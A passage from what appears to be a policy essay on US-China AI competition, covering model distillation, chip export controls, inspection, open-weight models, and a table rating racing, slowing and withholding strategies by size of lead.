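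This leaves some room for an agreement. Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. But American officials would probably want a way to check any promise. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in September 2025, Toner recalled that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in 2015 that China would stop stealing trade secrets to benefit its companies. She said the consensus is that the theft resumed within months.

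### What closing access costs

Racing and withholding support each other when American companies hide their models' reasoning and block suspicious accounts. These measures protect the companies' lead and also keep dangerous skills from developers who might publish them without safeguards. But Chinese officials may find it hard to tell which aim a restriction serves. After Washington briefly curbed foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, the American official Jacob Helberg said the purpose was to keep infrastructure safe (The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026)), but the curbs would also have helped preserve an American lead.

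Anthropic's defences against distillation may reduce its revenue, and how well they work depends partly on its competitors. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company has begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic and OpenAI have made their data harder to get, according to The Business Times. If one American company gives up revenue to block distillation and another does not, a Chinese follower still has a good model to distil. Competition among American companies can therefore make their common lead harder to protect.

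Closing access may also make Chinese companies more independent. The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier who never overtakes the American speedboat towing him. Bessent offered the same idea as reassurance in September, saying that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us". If he is right, American companies have less to fear from slowing down while China copies them, and some reason not to close access. Researchers at Chinese companies also suspect that AI which builds its own successors may need infrastructure that distillers will not have. A company that expects this has a further reason to stop copying and build its own.

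In Gan's diffusion equation, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from about 16 months to about 22 if its own research stays constant. Increasing that research by two-thirds would bring the time back to about 16 months and make the follower less dependent on the leader. ByteDance gave up distillation in July and has so far been falling behind, so the restrictions probably favour the leader at first.

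Restrictions of this kind also leave fewer developers at the frontier. Toner sees why people worried about catastrophe might welcome that, since two companies can coordinate more easily than ten and are easier for regulators to watch. But she warns that giving a few people very powerful technology has usually ended badly. Fedasiuk argues that if American developers produced only models that nobody could distil, this would protect two or three leading companies from competition and harm everyone who wants to build on their work.

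### What chip controls are for

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Toner directs a research centre whose analysis helped lead to controls on chip technology, yet she told Wiblin that there has been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the controls' goal. She said this was because hostility to China was one of the few things people in Washington agreed on, so they could support a policy that hurt China without saying how they would know whether it had worked.

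The controls could serve at least three purposes, and each calls for a different policy.

- A country that is racing would keep the controls as tight as it could for as long as possible.
- A country that is pacing would use them to hold the follower back while it does safety work. They add little to safety if the leader goes on at full speed.
- A country that is bargaining has to be willing to lift them in return for something, and the other side has to want the chips.

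American policy in 2026 did not follow any one of these strategies. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing licences for certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). By June the White House had held back from blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid inflaming tensions, as Collins (2026) reports in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*. In September the American trade representative said his side had taken national-security export controls "off the table" in trade talks with China, which would rule out using them to bargain over trade (*Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, The Korea Times, 2026).

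On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centres, which the existing rules allowed. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that will give companies based in China, or in some twenty other countries, more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. A frontier training run may need 10,000 chips or more, so the limit also applies to much smaller projects. Data centres that already provide such services must apply for a licence, and according to VOA some have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one.

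The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. The exemption has a security rationale, because Washington can police its own companies more easily than foreign ones. But it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, which makes it easier for Beijing to present the rule as protectionism.

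China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, the use of American law to govern what happens in other countries. It also said the rule went against understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry asked Washington to resolve the matter through consultation and promised countermeasures if it refused (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). One possible countermeasure involved China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China had suspended the ban, but the suspension was due to expire later that month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

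It is hard to tell the new rule's purpose from its timing. The Commerce Department published it on the day Trump left to meet Xi. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Trump often makes such threats before these meetings, which suggests that the rule was a bargaining move. But it also says that the department was hurrying to look tough after accusations that it had ignored chip smuggling. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China (ETV Bharat, *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026)). That week he also said China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (Head Topics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). This sounds more like a plan to keep China a certain distance behind than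 an offer to trade.

The restrictions did not end the talks, since Trump and Xi still met three days later. But they lose value as a bargaining tool as China learns to do without the restricted goods. The Korea Times article cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers will sell nearly 80 percent of the AI servers bought in China in 2026, with the foreign share falling from 34 to 21 percent. Some of that shift results from the controls themselves, and it doesn't show that Chinese chips can train frontier models. Still, Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the controls to widen the gap in the near term but leave China less vulnerable later. If he is right, Washington would get more by offering to relax them now than later.

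### Inspection and secrecy

Inspectors checking an agreement to slow down would need to know how large a company's training runs are, which chips it uses and what its unreleased models can do. A company protecting its lead hides the same facts from rivals and spies. The better it hides them, the less reason a rival has to believe it has slowed down.

Early access programmes that delay a model's public release, like those Anthropic and OpenAI run for defenders, show how strategies can undermine one another. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) proposes a similar delay to keep the American military ahead of its rivals. When a company is about to make a large advance, the military would get the model months before anyone else and build it into its own systems. The government would pay the company for the lost sales. Elbaum argues that by the time a rival had copied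 the public version, the next model would be nearly ready.

The two kinds of delay would look much the same from Beijing, because in both, Americans hold a model that nobody in China can examine. Analysts said China's priorities for the September talks included Mythos and how Washington would control the release of future models, according to The Standard's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). If the military regularly got exclusive access first, China would have reason to treat every delayed release as preparation for an attack, including those that companies delay to allow time for repairs. Anthropic could reduce this suspicion by making sure Chinese users get the repairs promptly.

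Chip controls can support inspection to some extent. The November rule requires data centres to find out who owns and controls their customers, and inspectors could use such records to check compliance with limits on training. But an agreement would need information about both countries' companies, and these records would help Washington monitor Chinese companies without helping Beijing monitor American ones.

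The dispute over distillation has also made informal contact harder. In July, as Washington accused Moonshot of copying, Chinese technology companies declined to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress, which observers took as a sign of growing caution (Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). Private meetings cannot replace inspections, but they are one of the easier ways for each side to learn what the other is building.

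### Open models and control

Publishing a model's weights helps resilience, because researchers and defenders can study the model without asking its developer, but it also makes it impossible to withhold the model's capabilities.

By July, according to The Standard, Washington was weighing limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities were considering curbs on foreign access to China's strongest models. The American measure would do little for nonproliferation, because criminals could still download the models, and it would stop law-abiding security teams from using them. It might protect American companies from flaws hidden in Chinese software, a concern Fedasiuk considers legitimate. The Chinese measure would do much more to keep a dangerous model from terrorists and criminals, but it would reduce the openness that China's commerce ministry cites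 as evidence of good faith.

Nonproliferation therefore depends on the Chinese companies that Washington has threatened to sanction. Bessent, who made the threat, had said in May that the talks would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. He could, for instance, offer to drop the threat if Moonshot and Zhipu agreed to delay publishing models with strong hacking skills. But the threat could also persuade Beijing that nonproliferation is another way to hold its companies back. American officials would find it easier to ask for a delay if American companies accepted the same rule and shared what they learned about the flaws.

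Delaying the release of a model's weights also reduces the conflict between openness and control. A developer can give defenders private access first and publish the weights once defenders have made the most urgent repairs, so researchers still get an open model. This works only if no other developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

### What each strategy is worth at different leads

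The table rates the strategies for a country one month, six months or two years ahead of its closest rival. **The ratings are the author's judgement.** They assume the rival publishes its best models, as most leading Chinese companies do, and that the lead does not grow by itself.

| Strategy | One month ahead | Six months ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing to extend the lead | Low: rivals match each advance before the leader can make much use of it | Low to medium: only quick uses, such as hacking, pay off in time | Low: the leader can slow down and still be ahead |
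| Slowing down alone | Low: the follower would soon overtake | Medium: in Gan's main scenario the leader can stop for about a year | High: the leader has time for long safety projects |
| Withholding a capability alone | Low: an equally capable open model would follow almost at once | Medium: defenders can make the most urgent repairs first | High: most attackers would have to wait years |
| Building resilience | High: little else helps once a capability has spread | High: repairs made during the lead outlast it | High: the capability still spreads in the end |
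| Agreeing with the rival to slow down | Low: a cheat could be ahead before inspectors noticed | Medium: inspectors have time to find a breach, at least at first | Low to medium: the leader has little reason to sign |
| Agreeing with the rival to withhold a capability from others | High: neither country can withhold it for long by itself | High: only the rival can delay its own open models | Medium: the leader can manage alone for a while |

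The six-month column is closest to the present gap between the United States and China. A longer lead makes slowing down and withholding more useful, so someone who opposes racing could still support measures that hold the follower back, such as stopping distillation. But those measures can make the follower less willing to sign the agreements in the last two rows, which matter most when leads are short.

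If AI began to improve itself fast enough for a lead to grow, both racing and an agreement that prevented the race would be worth more in every column. The ratings for withholding apply mainly to hacking, because controls on the materials for a biological weapon work even without a lead.
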